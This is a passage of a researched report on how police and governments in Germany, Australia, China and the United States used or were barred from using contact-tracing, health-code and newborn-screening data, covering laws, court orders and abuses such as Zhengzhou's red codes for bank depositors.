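Suppose that every guest at a restaurant on 29 November checked in with either Luca or the Corona-Warn-App, and that on 10 December a detective asks who was there between ten and midnight.

| Whom the detective asks | Luca | Corona-Warn-App |
|---|---|---|
| The operator of the server | The number of guests, their arrival and departure times, and encrypted contact records | Keys and visits shared by users who tested positive, without names |
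| The restaurant | Help in removing the outer layer of encryption | A copy of its QR code |
| The health department | Names, addresses and phone numbers, if the restaurant cooperates | Nothing from the app |
| A guest whom the police already know | That guest's own visits | That guest's own visits, and random identifiers from phones nearby |

With Luca, the detective can get the whole list by persuading two parties. With the Corona-Warn-App, persuading everyone in the table's first three rows would still not produce a name. If the detective faked an infection, the app would warn the other guests on their own screens, and the detective could only hope that some of them got in touch. The main difference is that the Corona-Warn-App never connected venue visits with a name on any server. 9to5Mac attributed the difference to the Apple and Google system not tracking locations, but the German app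 did store venue visits on the phone.

Corona-Warn-App data would also be available for less time. Phones delete the Bluetooth identifiers they have received after about 14 days, whereas venues could keep the Luca list for four weeks, so Luca would still have had it on 20 December.

The Corona-Warn-App had limited use for investigators. If the police seized two phones and extracted the stored data, they could take the daily keys from one, recalculate its identifiers and search for them on the other. A match would show that the two phones had been close together, and when. This could help to test a suspect's claim never to have met a victim, but the police would already have to know both people, so they could not have used this method to find the witnesses in Mainz.

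### Objections to the decentralised design

Hoepman mainly criticizes Apple and Google for putting most of the system in the phone's operating system, which the health authority's app merely connects to. The companies decide which apps may connect, forbid those apps to use the phone's location and limit how often they may check for matches. These restrictions protected German users from their own government, which could not have turned the Corona-Warn-App into an app like TraceTogether without the companies' help. They also meant that two American companies, rather than the elected governments responsible for public health, set the terms on which countries could trace contacts by phone.

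Hoepman also argues that the framework creates a dormant capacity for mass surveillance. The code for recording contacts comes with every modern Apple and Google phone and, unlike an ordinary app's code, stays there when the user deletes the app. The function is off until the user agrees to turn it on, and Apple or Google could add a similar one through an update anyway. But Hoepman points out that an operating system would have trouble interpreting an ordinary app's data, even though it can read them. With exposure notification, the system doesn't have to interpret an app's data because it collects and stores the contacts itself. How serious the risk is depends largely on how much one trusts the two companies.

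A further criticism is that the design does not technically prevent centralised tracing. The phone gives the app the day and risk score of each match, and the app's code determines what happens to this data. A health authority could therefore write an app that reported every match to its server, along with the user's name if the app had asked for it. The companies could refuse to approve such an app, but this safeguard depends on their policy, which could change.

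Whether the data stay on the phone also depends on how well the companies implement the system. In April 2021 AppCensus, a firm that tests apps for privacy, reported that Android phones were copying the identifiers they sent and received into the system log, which some apps pre-installed by phone makers could read. Anyone who collected those logs could have tried to work out who had tested positive and whom they had met. AppCensus had no evidence that anyone had done so, and Google said it was distributing a fix. The protocol itself was sound, but users could not have discovered this fault in its implementation.

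Under this design, health authorities do not learn whom the app has warned unless those people come forward, so they cannot phone them, check that they are isolating or notice that several infections began in the same restaurant. Users who test positive also have to choose to warn others. Kommunal's *Forderung*, an article in a magazine for local government, quotes Uwe Lübking of the German Association of Towns and Municipalities as saying that only around 60% did so. Uploads in Singapore were about as patchy, even though officials there could call people and ask for their data.

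Luca was supposed to give health departments the names that the Corona-Warn-App did not provide, but the departments could use those names only if they had time to call people. According to a government answer to Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, the city's districts gave up general contact tracing and recommended the Corona-Warn-App for the whole population. They still traced individual contacts for vulnerable groups and for outbreaks in places such as care homes, which the government said they could do effectively without Luca.

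## Australia: an app closed by law and check-in records left open

German prosecutors believed they could weigh a legal bar on police use against the seriousness of a crime. Australia's federal parliament ruled out such weighing in its law for COVIDSafe, the national contact-tracing app. From May 2020, almost any use of the app's data outside contact tracing was a crime, even if another law allowed it. The states then introduced check-in apps for shops and venues without comparable laws. In December 2020, less than three weeks after Western Australia launched its app, police there obtained an order for the records of people who had attended a race meeting where a man was murdered.

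### How COVIDSafe stored contacts

The federal government launched COVIDSafe on 26 April 2020 and modelled it on TraceTogether, according to the Department of Health's *Report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2021). The phone kept contact logs for 21 days, and they likewise left it only if a user who tested positive agreed to upload them. Uploaded logs went to the National COVIDSafe Data Store, the only place they could be decrypted. State and territory health officials then looked up the likely close contacts through a web portal. Users registered with a name or alias, phone number, postcode and age range.

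As in Singapore, the government held the decryption keys. The software would not have stopped officials from decrypting an uploaded log for the police, so users depended on the law to prevent it.

### Part VIIIA of the Privacy Act

The health minister first protected the data with an emergency order that already overrode other laws. Parliament replaced it with a new Part VIIIA of the Privacy Act, in force from 16 May 2020. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* (2020), it became an offence to:

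- collect, use or disclose the app's data for any purpose outside a short permitted list
- upload data from a phone without the user's consent
- keep uploaded data on a database outside Australia, or disclose them to someone abroad, unless a health official did so to trace contacts
- decrypt data stored on a phone
- require anyone to install the app, run it or upload data, or penalise them for refusing, for example by denying them a job or entry to a shop.

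Each offence carried up to five years in prison, a fine, or both. *Privacy protections for COVIDSafe App enshrined in law* (2020), an Australian Government press release, put the maximum fine at about A$63,000.

Health staff could use the data to trace contacts, and the agency running the data store could use them to support contact tracing and keep the system secure. Police could use them only to investigate breaches of Part VIIIA. Parliament made no exception for murder or terrorism, although Singapore's later and narrower restriction did.

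Section 94ZD cancelled the effect of any Australian law that would have permitted or required a forbidden use, so a warrant gave police no authority over the data. A later Act could restore their access only by expressly overriding Part VIIIA. Section 94Z also barred law enforcement bodies and intelligence agencies from running the data store.

The definition of protected app data excluded information that contact tracers obtained from other sources, such as an interview with an infected person, so ordinary state law still applied to their notes of it.

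Part VIIIA also required the government to delete the data. Once satisfied that the app was no longer necessary or effective, the health minister had to set an end date, after which the administrator had to stop collecting data and delete what it had stored. The minister ended collection on 16 August 2022, and officials finished deleting the data within seven weeks, according to the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023). Part VIIIA lapsed in November 2022. The privacy commissioner, Angelene Falk, confirmed the deletion in *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2022* (2022) but found that the department had not done enough to tell users that it could no longer collect their data.

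### App data in the hands of intelligence agencies

Under Part VIIIA, people who incidentally collected COVIDSafe data while lawfully collecting other data committed no offence if they deleted the app data as soon as practicable after noticing it and did not otherwise access or use it. An officer who copied a suspect's phone under a warrant could therefore use the messages as evidence but not the app's contact log.

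Intelligence agencies did pick up app data in this way. Falk's *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2020* (2020) gives the findings of the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, the watchdog for six agencies, including the domestic security service and the signals intelligence service. The watchdog found that agencies had collected app data incidentally, but saw no evidence that any agency had decrypted, accessed or used it. Its office said incidental collection could happen when agencies carried out warrants, for example, according to iTnews' *COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months*. The OAIC's *COVIDSafe Report November 2020–May 2021* (2021), from Falk's office, reported further incidental collection and found that agencies were taking reasonable steps to quarantine and delete the data. The watchdog's last review, in late 2022, again found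 no evidence that anyone had read the data.

These findings are reassuring but limited. The first review relied largely on briefings and the agencies' written procedures, and inspections were still to come. The watchdog also did not oversee the police. However, the logs were of little use without the data store's key, and seeking help from the store would have been a crime.

### SafeWA and the Motorplex murder

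Western Australia launched SafeWA on 25 November 2020. Users scanned a QR code when they entered a venue, and the app sent their name, email address, phone number, the venue and the time to a state database. Premier Mark McGowan promised that only authorised contact tracers would have access to the data. Checking in became compulsory at many venues on 5 December, with penalties of up to a year in prison or a A$50,000 fine (Morris and Bunn 2023, *When Trust Fails Purpose*). Police commissioner Chris Dawson issued the direction in his other role as state emergency coordinator. By June 2021 more than 1.9 million people had registered, in a state of under 2.7 million.

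On 12 December a gunman killed Nick Martin, a former leader of the Rebels motorcycle gang, at the Perth Motorplex. Two days later police obtained an order requiring the health department to produce the check-in records. A justice of the peace could issue such an order, which was meant for business records, and refusing to comply without a reasonable excuse was an offence. The department handed over data on 1,639 check-ins on 23 December. Morris and Bunn doubt that a health department's records count as business records, but the state's lawyers advised that they did, and no court tested the question.

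*Police in Australia co-opted COVID-19 apps to fight crime* (McGuirk 2022, Associated Press) reports that police received the data of 2,439 people at the race. This may be the total for all successful police requests, since Morris and Bunn count more than 2,400 people across all of them.

The check-in records probably did not help the investigation. Police said they wanted to use them to find witnesses. The killer had entered through a hole in the fence, presumably without checking in, and detectives identified him through phone location data, security cameras, footprints and a gunsmith's records. He pleaded guilty, so there was no trial to show what, if anything, the check-in data had added.

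By late May 2021, police had applied for SafeWA data seven times, six times with an order and once with a simple request. ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times*, reporting on an inquiry by the state's auditor general, lists a stabbing, a possible quarantine breach and an assault that left someone with a cut lip among the other matters under investigation. The health department supplied data for three of the seven applications.

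The auditor general also found that the department did not check SafeWA's access logs for improper use, so it might never have known if an employee had looked up a neighbour's visits. The cloud host, Amazon Web Services, managed the encryption keys, so it could also have opened the records.

### The premier's request and the June 2021 law

The head of the health department wrote to Dawson on 12 March 2021, warning that police access could undermine public confidence. Police then applied for access three more times, without success. McGowan learned of the access in April. According to iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*, he asked the police to stop, and Dawson replied that officers could lawfully use any information unless a law expressly forbade it.

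Dawson defended the refusal on the grounds that police had a duty to investigate crime and the app's terms allowed lawful disclosure. He called the circumstances exceptional and said police had obtained information only twice out of 249 million check-ins. The auditor general later counted three occasions, and one order covered 1,639 check-ins. A cut lip is also hard to describe as an exceptional circumstance, though Dawson said he had stepped in to stop one further request. But he was right about the terms, because the app's original privacy policy warned that the law might require the department to disclose data. That warning contradicted what the premier had told the public.

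The government revealed the police access on 15 June 2021, when it introduced a bill that parliament passed two days later. The new Act limited the use of check-in records to contact tracing and closely related purposes, and banned their use in general criminal investigations. It covered data collected since 5 December 2020 and stopped any police order that the department had not yet fulfilled. Individuals who broke the ban faced up to three years in prison. The Act also covered paper registers, which businesses had to store securely and destroy after 28 days (Coade, 2021, *WA Police murder investigation using QR contact tracing data prompts law reform*).

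McGowan blamed the loophole on how quickly the state had built the app. That is a weak excuse, since the federal parliament had passed Part VIIIA six months before SafeWA's launch, and Western Australia had signed an agreement in August 2020 on how it would handle COVIDSafe data. Morris and Bunn argue that the Act's brevity and quick passage also show the state could have protected the data from the start.

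Police also ran Western Australia's travel permit system, the G2G Pass. They used its records in more than a dozen investigations, including some into drug offences and a breached restraining order.

### Other states, the ACT and New Zealand

Queensland police also used a search warrant to get records from the Check In Qld app after someone stole an officer's gun and taser at a hotel. Wilson (2021) reports in *Who's been looking at your check-in data?* that the force then told officers not to seek such warrants except in extraordinary circumstances. This was an internal policy that the force could change.

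Victoria's health department and its government services agency refused three police requests in December 2020. The department also refused requests from the federal police and from a credit-checking firm that wanted business details, as well as a later request for the names of people who had checked in at a petrol station in Mildura, according to iTnews' *AFP, Vic Police and Illion requested Victorian QR code data*. But such refusals can fail in court. 3AW's *‘They tried to keep it secret’* reported that the state's Supreme Court, in a dispute between the department and the workplace safety regulator, ruled that contact-tracing information had no "absolute protection". In December 2021 Victoria made it an offence to use tracing information for purposes other than public health, with exceptions that included imminent threats to life, health, safety or welfare.

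The Australian Capital Territory (ACT) passed a law on check-in data in September 2021, although nobody had suggested that its police had used the data. According to ACT Hansard (2021), the record of the territory's parliament, the law allowed personal check-in information to be used as evidence only in cases about contact-tracing rules or misuse of the data. The health minister, Rachel Stephen-Smith, thought the information would have little value as evidence because police had better ways to find out who had visited a venue. The government rejected an opposition amendment to make it an offence for authorised officials to misuse the data, arguing that existing sanctions were tougher (ACT Hansard, 2021).

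iTnews' *WA moves to plug legislative gaps after cops access check-in app data* reported that New South Wales had confined check-in data to health staff by June 2021. The state's services agency told Wilson it destroyed the records after 28 days, and state police said they had not accessed any.

New Zealand combined a safer design with a legal ban. Its app stored visits on users' phones, not in a central database. The government also amended its pandemic legislation to make it an offence to use contact-tracing records for any other purpose, punishable by a fine of up to NZ$12,000 or six months in prison. Koi Tū, a research centre whose fellow Andrew Chen had campaigned for the change, noted that the offence covered paper records too. People had reported being stalked by someone who had taken their details from a shop's register.

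Australia never had a single nationwide rule on law enforcement access to check-in data. In October 2021 Adam Bandt, a member of the federal parliament, introduced a bill to ban such access nationwide. The Lawyer Mag's *MP files bill to protect COVID-19 check-in data* quotes the bill's explanatory note, which criticised the fact that some places still allowed access with a warrant while others prohibited it.

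### How little COVIDSafe contributed

More than 7.9 million people registered for COVIDSafe, but only 792 users uploaded their data in over two years, and those uploads identified 2,829 potential close contacts. Just 13 of the uploads came after May 2021, although Australia's largest waves of infection were still to come.

Vogt, Haire and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of digital contact tracing for COVID-19 in New South Wales, Australia*, followed the app's use in the country's most populous state from May to November 2020. Of 619 people with locally acquired infections, 137 had used the app while infectious. Health staff opened the data of 92 of them and found at least one suggested contact for 32. The app suggested 205 contacts, of whom 79 met the official definition of a close contact. Many of the others were neighbours on the other side of a wall or people in separate cars at a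 testing site.

Conventional tracing had already found 62 of the 79 close contacts the app identified. The remaining 17 were 0.07% of the more than 25,300 close contacts recorded in that period, and none became infected. Vogt and colleagues estimated that the app detected only 15% of the close contacts who were probably using it. Staff said the app added to their work without speeding it up.

The health department judged the app more favourably in its 2021 report, stating that it had found contacts whom tracers would otherwise have missed and blaming its limited use on Australia's low infection rate. Vogt and colleagues' results cover only New South Wales, whereas 661 of the 792 uploads came from Victoria, so the app may have done better there. But no published evidence supported the department's claim that every case found through the app had prevented an outbreak, and the New South Wales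 results suggest otherwise.

### Whether the law kept police away

No police force is known to have used COVIDSafe data, largely because the data had little value and not only because of Part VIIIA. Only 44 people in the country uploaded logs between mid-November 2020 and mid-May 2021, the period that included the Motorplex murder. Even with full access to the data store, detectives would have learned nothing about the crowd unless someone in it had later tested positive and agreed to upload their logs. From SafeWA, detectives got 1,639 check-ins at the Motorplex on the day of the murder.

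COVIDSafe might have been more useful to police once they had a suspect's phone, since a decrypted log would have identified people the suspect had met in the previous three weeks. In Singapore, police could demand such logs and far more of the population took part, but police made one request in two years and got nothing useful from it. Australian police would probably have made few requests too.

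Part VIIIA was also meant to encourage people to use the app, and here too its effect is uncertain. In a June 2020 survey, 44% of adults said they had downloaded COVIDSafe, but only 22% of the infected people Vogt and colleagues studied were using it. Early surveys found that some people feared government tracking despite the criminal penalties. Nobody can tell from these figures whether uptake would have been lower without the law.

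Western Australia provides better evidence that a statutory bar works, because the data and the police stayed the same while the law changed. Before June 2021, police kept their access despite the premier's public promise, a warning from the head of the health department and a direct request from the premier. The Act then closed the records to police, including those covered by outstanding orders, but it came too late for the people whose details they already had.

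## China: health codes and mass health checks

Police in Singapore, Germany and Western Australia used data from health systems in criminal investigations. In China, officials could also use the health system itself to restrict people's movements, because a coloured code on a person's phone determined whether they could board a train or enter a shop. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, turned the codes of 1,317 bank customers red for reasons unrelated to Covid-19. In 2017, the government of Xinjiang, a region in the northwest, told health workers to collect blood at free medical check-ups and send it to the police for DNA profiling.

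### How the health codes worked

Shenzhen and Hangzhou introduced the first health codes in early February 2020. Shenzhen is home to Tencent, the company behind the phone app WeChat, and Hangzhou is home to Alibaba, the company behind Alipay. According to *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance* (Cong, 2021), Hangzhou's government wanted a way to get people back to work safely, and Alibaba had a code running within four days. More than 200 cities adopted similar codes over the next few weeks.

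1. The user opened the local code inside WeChat or Alipay and entered a name, national identity number, home address, health details and recent travel.
2. The system combined these answers with data from hospitals, transport operators and phone companies. TechNode's *We read the technical standards for China's health code* (2020) lists other permitted sources, including test results, temperature checks and signals from phones that had stayed too long in a risk area.
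3. The system calculated a risk level and issued a coloured QR code. Green allowed free movement, yellow meant a week of quarantine and red meant two weeks.
4. People in quarantine reported their health in the app every day. A yellow code turned green after seven normal reports in a row, and a red one after 14.

Staff checked the colour of people's health codes at metro stations, housing compounds, shops and offices. Many places also made visitors scan a QR code at the door, which recorded the visit. No law required anyone to use a health code, but people needed one to take a bus or buy groceries. Neighbourhood workers visited people with yellow or red codes to make sure they stayed at home, and brought them food and medicine.

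By 24 February 2020, more than 50 million people had signed up for health codes in Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou. Of their codes, 98.2% were green, which left nearly a million people with yellow or red ones, according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times' *Coronavirus*. One man's code turned red the day before he travelled back to work in Hangzhou, and he did not know why. Officers turned him away at two motorway exits and let him through at a third.

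A health code estimated how likely someone was to have caught the virus but, unlike TraceTogether, did not detect contacts. Cong points out that nobody could check this estimate without knowing the data and the formula, and found no study of whether the codes worked. Someone wrongly given a red code therefore had little evidence to challenge it with except a negative test.

### Who held the data and what reached the police

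China's national standards, published in April 2020, called for each region to run its own health code database rather than share a single one, with a national platform as a directory for looking up other regions' records. Regions also set the risk levels and handled complaints, so people had to dispute a code with the authorities that had issued it. Ant Financial, the Alibaba affiliate that runs Alipay, told the New York Times that government departments set the rules and controlled the data.

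Thornton's *Grid Meets Web* describes the power that health codes gave local officials, who could change the rules that produced the colours, add their own data and read what the apps collected. In Suzhou, Alibaba's cloud division changed the formula at officials' request so that they could track "key populations". Officials there could mark the city's eight million migrant workers as provisionally safe and later withdraw that status. A Hangzhou data official said that local departments were reluctant to share their data because it gave them power.

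The New York Times analysed the software behind the Alipay health code in early 2020. As soon as a user agreed to share personal data, a part of the program labelled "reportInfoAndLocationToPolice" sent the user's location, city and an identifying number to a server. Each scan at a checkpoint also appeared to send the user's current location, which could have let the authorities follow people over time. The app did not make this clear to users, although the state news agency Xinhua and a police social media account had described the police as a crucial partner in developing the system. Ant's general counsel replied that the company required developers to obtain users' consent, and that governments and companies around the world were cooperating on epidemic control.

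The label is good evidence that the developers intended the data to go to the police, but not of what the police did with them. The newspaper wrote only that the system "appears" to share information with the police. Thornton states that the local police controlled the server, but cites the same article.

Some cities tried to give the codes a permanent role. In May 2020 Hangzhou proposed adding medical records, check-up results and lifestyle data, and ranking residents on a colour gradient. That September Suzhou tried out a "civilisation code", which scored people on things like their behaviour in traffic and their volunteering. Critics attacked both plans. Hangzhou backed down and called its proposal just a design idea, and Suzhou ended its trial after three days. Unlike Zhengzhou's officials, both cities had announced their plans, which gave people the chance to object.

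### Red codes for bank depositors in Zhengzhou

In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan stopped customers from withdrawing their savings and blamed a system upgrade. The police were investigating a shareholder for a financial crime. Depositors protested outside the banking regulator's Zhengzhou office in late May, and more planned to come in June. From about 11 June, many found that their health codes had turned red. Some who arrived by train could not leave the station, because their codes turned red when they scanned the QR code at the exit.

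The codes also turned red for people who had never set out. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports that a depositor in Qingdao, several hundred kilometres away, said her Zhengzhou code turned red when she scanned the city's QR code from home, and that her Qingdao code turned red a week later. A depositor in Zhengzhou said the codes of four relatives in her registered household had also turned red. They all turned green again the same day, after the story had spread in the media.

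Zhengzhou's discipline inspectors, who investigate Party members and officials, published their findings on 22 June. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, they counted 1,317 depositors with red codes. Of these, 446 had arrived in Henan and scanned a venue's code, and 871 were outside the province. Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, the head and deputy head of the social governance department in the city's epidemic control centre, decided to give the depositors red codes. Two officials responsible for social stability and health codes carried out the decision with a deputy manager of the city's data company.

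The inspectors called it a typical abuse of power. Feng lost his Party and government posts. Zhang received a serious Party warning and a demotion, and the other three received demerits, one of them serious. All five punishments were internal disciplinary measures. Chen Zhi, a Shanghai lawyer, told Sixth Tone that any legal liability would depend on a further investigation. The inspectors did not explain in their findings how the officials had obtained the names of the banks' customers, which they almost certainly needed to pick out 1,317 depositors.

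Three weeks later, depositors' codes turned red again. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) quotes depositors in several provinces who were affected on the day that about 400 people planned to gather in Zhengzhou. One man said that officials in Shenzhen had taken him to a quarantine centre. The city's data bureau blamed technical issues during an overnight upgrade and claimed to have fixed them by 8 a.m. One woman's code turned green within minutes of her calling the city's hotline at about that time, which is consistent with both the bureau's explanation and the depositors' suspicions. But unless other people's codes changed too, it is hard to believe that a fault happened to affect these depositors on that day.

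The protests continued despite the red codes. In early July, several thousand depositors gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, where police and men in white shirts beat many of them, according to Thornton.

### Complaints from lawyers and activists

Human rights lawyers have described similar trouble with their codes, before and after the red codes in Zhengzhou. In the Los Angeles Times article *China's COVID health apps being used for social and political control* (2022), Wang Yu says her local code turned yellow the day after she travelled to Datong in March 2022 to advise people on human rights cases, although she had no symptoms. After hours of phone calls and three negative tests, an official offered to change the code to green, and it changed ten minutes later. That August, two months before a Communist Party congress, her Beijing code stopped working properly. She left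 the capital for her parents' home, and the code did not turn green until late November. Wang Quanzhang, another rights lawyer, had trouble with his code on a flight from Wuhan to Beijing and called the system "an electronic handcuff".

Neither account proves that anyone singled the lawyers out. Codes often changed without explanation, and a passenger travelling with Wang Quanzhang had the same problem. Beijing's police and health commission did not respond to questions about Wang Yu's case. But her experience in Datong shows that an official could override the calculated colour within minutes.

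### Why the law did not prevent it

China had rules against using health codes in this way. In a 2021 document, the State Council, the country's cabinet, said that no one should use personal information collected for disease control for other purposes. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires processing to relate directly to "a clear and reasonable purpose". The law generally requires consent, except in cases such as public health emergencies, and whoever holds the data must delete them once they have served their purpose. Turning a depositor's code red to keep them out of Zhengzhou met none of these conditions.

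For enforcement, the law relies on higher-level government bodies to correct lower ones, a provision that Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, called "very weak" in the South China Morning Post's *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code*. In Germany, a data protection commissioner who did not answer to the police or prosecutors could at least declare the Mainz request illegal, and in Western Australia the auditor general could publish how often police had obtained records. Chinese courts, by contrast, answer to the Communist Party. Feng was executive deputy head of Zhengzhou's Party commission for political and legal affairs, the type of body through which the Party supervises the police, prosecutors and courts. One Zhengzhou resident did file a legal petition against the provincial health authority over a wrongly changed code.

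Public criticism had more effect. Social media users compared the code to a "good citizen certificate". Hu Xijin, a nationalist commentator who usually defends the government, warned that misusing the codes could undermine support for its Covid-19 measures. The outcry led the authorities to investigate and discipline the five people in June, but the officials had already stopped depositors from travelling. After the July incident, a commentary in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, called for severe punishment.

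The depositors had less opportunity to resist than people whose data police obtain for an investigation. In Mainz, officers with a list of names still had to contact the guests, who could refuse to talk. In Zhengzhou, a few people changed entries in a database, and staff at stations and shops across the city enforced the decision without knowing the reason for it. Nobody had to arrest or charge the depositors, so they had no warrant or charge to challenge.

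### What happened to the data after 2022

The central government abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December 2022. On 13 December it shut down the national travel code, a separate system that used phone data to record where people had been. Caixin's *China Unplugs Travel Tracking System as Covid Curbs Ease* (2022) reported that the operator would delete all user data. Zhang's *China's Three Telecom Giants to Delete Users' Mobile Travel Data* (2022) reported that the three state-owned phone companies had promised the same.

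Local governments made very different choices about what to do with their health codes. Guangdong announced in February 2023 that it was deleting the data from its code. That March, the city of Wuxi deleted one billion records in the presence of an outside auditor and a notary, and shut down 40 apps. Shanghai kept its code for other public services, while Beijing and Guizhou merged theirs into general government platforms. One person close to a provincial capital's data system told the South China Morning Post that its pandemic data would probably end up in a police database, but no other source has confirmed this.

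Deleting the data did not always end the tracking. In September 2022 Guangdong's police introduced a "residence code" that links each person's identity number to their address. Thornton describes it as mandatory for residents and as a replacement for the health code.

Chinese lawyers and officials argued openly for deleting the COVID-19 data. In Sixth Tone's *Citing Privacy, Wuxi Deletes 1 Billion Pieces of COVID-19 Data*, the law professor Zhao Hong says that the health apps had lost their legitimacy and deletion was safer than removing names, which might not fully protect people. In March 2023, delegates to the national parliament and its advisory body proposed deleting or anonymising the data. They also had practical reasons, as a hacker had offered in August 2022 to sell what appeared to be the records of 48.5 million users of Shanghai's code for $4,000.

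### Physicals for All and DNA collection in Xinjiang

Physicals for All began in Xinjiang in 2016 as a programme of free annual check-ups. The government said it wanted to detect major diseases, improve care and create a digital health record for every resident. State media carried accounts from people who had been treated for illnesses they had not known about, which in some cases saved their lives.

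In February 2017 the regional government authorised a population registration programme to collect biometric data from everyone aged 12 to 65. It also covered "focus personnel", people whom the authorities considered a threat to the regime, and their families, regardless of age. Human Rights Watch found the official guidelines on a local government website and included a translation in *China* (2017), which shows how the work was divided.

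| Data | Who collected them | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, fingerprints and iris scans | Party officials and police, at home visits or collection points | The registration programme's database |
| Blood types | County health bureaus, at Physicals for All | County police |
| DNA, as blood on a card | County health bureaus, at Physicals for All | County police, for profiling |

The programme linked all of this to each person's national identity number. The police also had to make sure a person's data were complete before dealing with any household registration matter, such as school enrolment or a passport application.

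The guidelines are strong evidence of what the government intended, and several local governments issued their own versions, but they do not show how many DNA profiles the police made. Xinhua's attendance figures for the check-ups are not counts of DNA samples either. Xinhua reported that 18.8 million people attended in 2017. Biometric Update's *Thermo Fisher and American genetics expert awaken to misuse of DNA technology* gives 36 million, also from Xinhua, which is far more than Xinjiang's population of about 24.5 million and presumably counts people who attended in more than one year.

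Many participants probably did not know that the police would receive their blood. Press reports and official documents on the check-ups mentioned ultrasounds, heart tests and routine blood work, but not DNA. The DNA guidelines did not require consent or let anyone opt out, although state media stressed that the check-ups were voluntary. A Uyghur man from Kashgar told Human Rights Watch that his neighbourhood committee had demanded that residents take part, and that refusing would have looked like disloyalty. He never received his results. He attended in 2016, before the DNA guidelines were issued, so his account is evidence of pressure to attend but not of DNA collection.

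A chilling effect depends on people being able to stay away, and in Xinjiang staying away from the check-ups was itself risky. Purpose limitation would not have helped much either, because the Xinjiang government planned the police use before health workers took the samples, whereas police elsewhere asked for data that a health system already had. The check-ups gave the government a convenient way to reach millions of people.

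The government said the registration programme would support "scientific decision-making", poverty relief and social stability. Under the guidelines, staff were to protect people's legal rights and not leak data. The authorities said they had bought their DNA equipment for internal use. In 2022 the UN human rights office criticised the collection and retention of biometric data in Xinjiang in a wider assessment that found possible crimes against humanity, according to CSW's *UN alleges China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang* (2022). The Chinese government accused the UN office of distorting China's laws and policies, in a reply quoted in WorldECR (2022).

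The police also collected DNA without using health checks. Human Rights Watch reported in May 2017 that police across China were taking blood from people they did not suspect of any crime, for a searchable national database. By 2022 it had reported similar collection from villagers and children in Tibet.

### Equipment suppliers and scientific journals

Xinjiang's police bought some of their DNA sequencers from Thermo Fisher Scientific, an American company. When Human Rights Watch asked about this in 2017, the company said it could not monitor how customers used all of its products. In February 2019 it stopped selling the equipment in Xinjiang (Meyer, 2019, *Biotech Giant Thermo Fisher Stops Selling DNA Sequencers in Repressive Chinese Region*).

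After the withdrawal, Chinese firms still sold equipment from Thermo Fisher and from Promega, another American supplier, to the police, according to contracts the New York Times found in 2021. Biometric Update's *China easily gets around US biometrics bans in Uyghur region* explains that such resale could be legal despite US export restrictions. Thermo Fisher said it had procedures to stop its authorised distributors from reselling to the Xinjiang government, but the contracts involved other firms. The Intercept reported in 2022 that a broker also supplied Thermo Fisher's kits to police in Tibet.

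In January 2024, it became public that Thermo Fisher had halted sales in Tibet too. According to Fortune's *A US biotech company has halted sales of DNA kits in Tibet* (2024), the company maintained that its sales there had been "consistent with routine forensic investigation in an area of this size". Wang and Moreau (2024), in *US Company Must Stop Supplying China's Regime DNA Surveillance Tech*, welcomed the decision but objected that the company could still sell to police in the rest of China. Resellers can also move equipment between provinces, so a ban on sales in two regions is easy to get around.

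Researchers sequenced the DNA of more than 200 Uyghurs and Kazakhs without meeting ethical standards, according to Biometric Update's *Thermo Fisher will no longer sell DNA kits in Tibet*. In 2023 the journal *Forensic Science International: Genetics* retracted a 2019 paper on these samples because the researchers lacked the necessary ethical approval. In February 2024 *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted 18 papers by researchers in China after a review found that their consent documents did not match the research. The retractions do not establish that any of the samples came from Physicals for All.

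## Newborn screening blood spots in the United States and Sweden

Hospitals in New Jersey and Sweden took blood from babies to test them for disease. Unlike in Xinjiang, the police asked for the samples only years later. In 2021, New Jersey's state police used a nine-year-old boy's blood spot to build a case against his father. Swedish police used a sample from 1978 to help solve the 2003 murder of the foreign minister, Anna Lindh.

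### What the cards contain and why laboratories keep them

Newborn screening tests for rare disorders that can kill or disable a child unless treatment starts early. One of the first disorders screened for was phenylketonuria (PKU), which damages the brain unless the child follows a special diet. A nurse pricks the baby's heel within about two days of birth and lets the blood soak into a paper card. In New Jersey the card holds five spots, and the state laboratory tests them for 61 disorders, according to the New Jersey Department of Health's *Public Notice of Change to Newborn Screening Program's Retention Policy* (2024). Parents there can refuse only on religious grounds.

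The tests leave some blood on the card, called the residual dried blood spot. This blood contains the baby's entire DNA, which remains readable for decades. Laboratories keep the cards to recheck doubtful results, check their equipment and develop tests for more disorders. Some states also allow medical research on them. Critics doubt that laboratories need every baby's blood for these purposes. In the parents' suit against New Jersey, their lawyers pointed out that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention supplies laboratories with artificial samples for quality checks, and argued that the state could ask parents' permission to keep real ones.

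No national rule sets how long a state may keep the cards. *Genetic Privacy on Trial*, an article in a University of North Carolina law journal, lists retention periods ranging from six months to forever and names Connecticut as one of the few states that limit the use of blood spots as evidence in court. New York cut its period from as long as 27 years to 10 years in January 2025, according to the Wadsworth Center, the state's public health laboratory.

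### The New Jersey subpoena

New Jersey's state police had DNA from a 1996 sexual assault and had narrowed the suspects to three brothers and their male children, but did not have enough evidence for a warrant to take anyone's DNA. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's *Verified Complaint* (2022) describes what they did instead.

1. In about August 2021 they served a subpoena on the state's newborn screening laboratory for the card of a boy born in 2012.
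2. They sequenced the boy's DNA and compared it with the crime scene DNA using genetic genealogy, which infers family relationships from shared DNA. They concluded that he was the suspect's child.
3. They cited this result to get a warrant for a swab from the boy's father, whom prosecutors then charged.

This account comes from the office defending the father, and it describes the police's reasoning only as far as the defence knew it. The office argued that analysing the boy's DNA was itself a search that required a warrant. The police had used a child who was not a suspect to get evidence they could not then lawfully have taken from his father.

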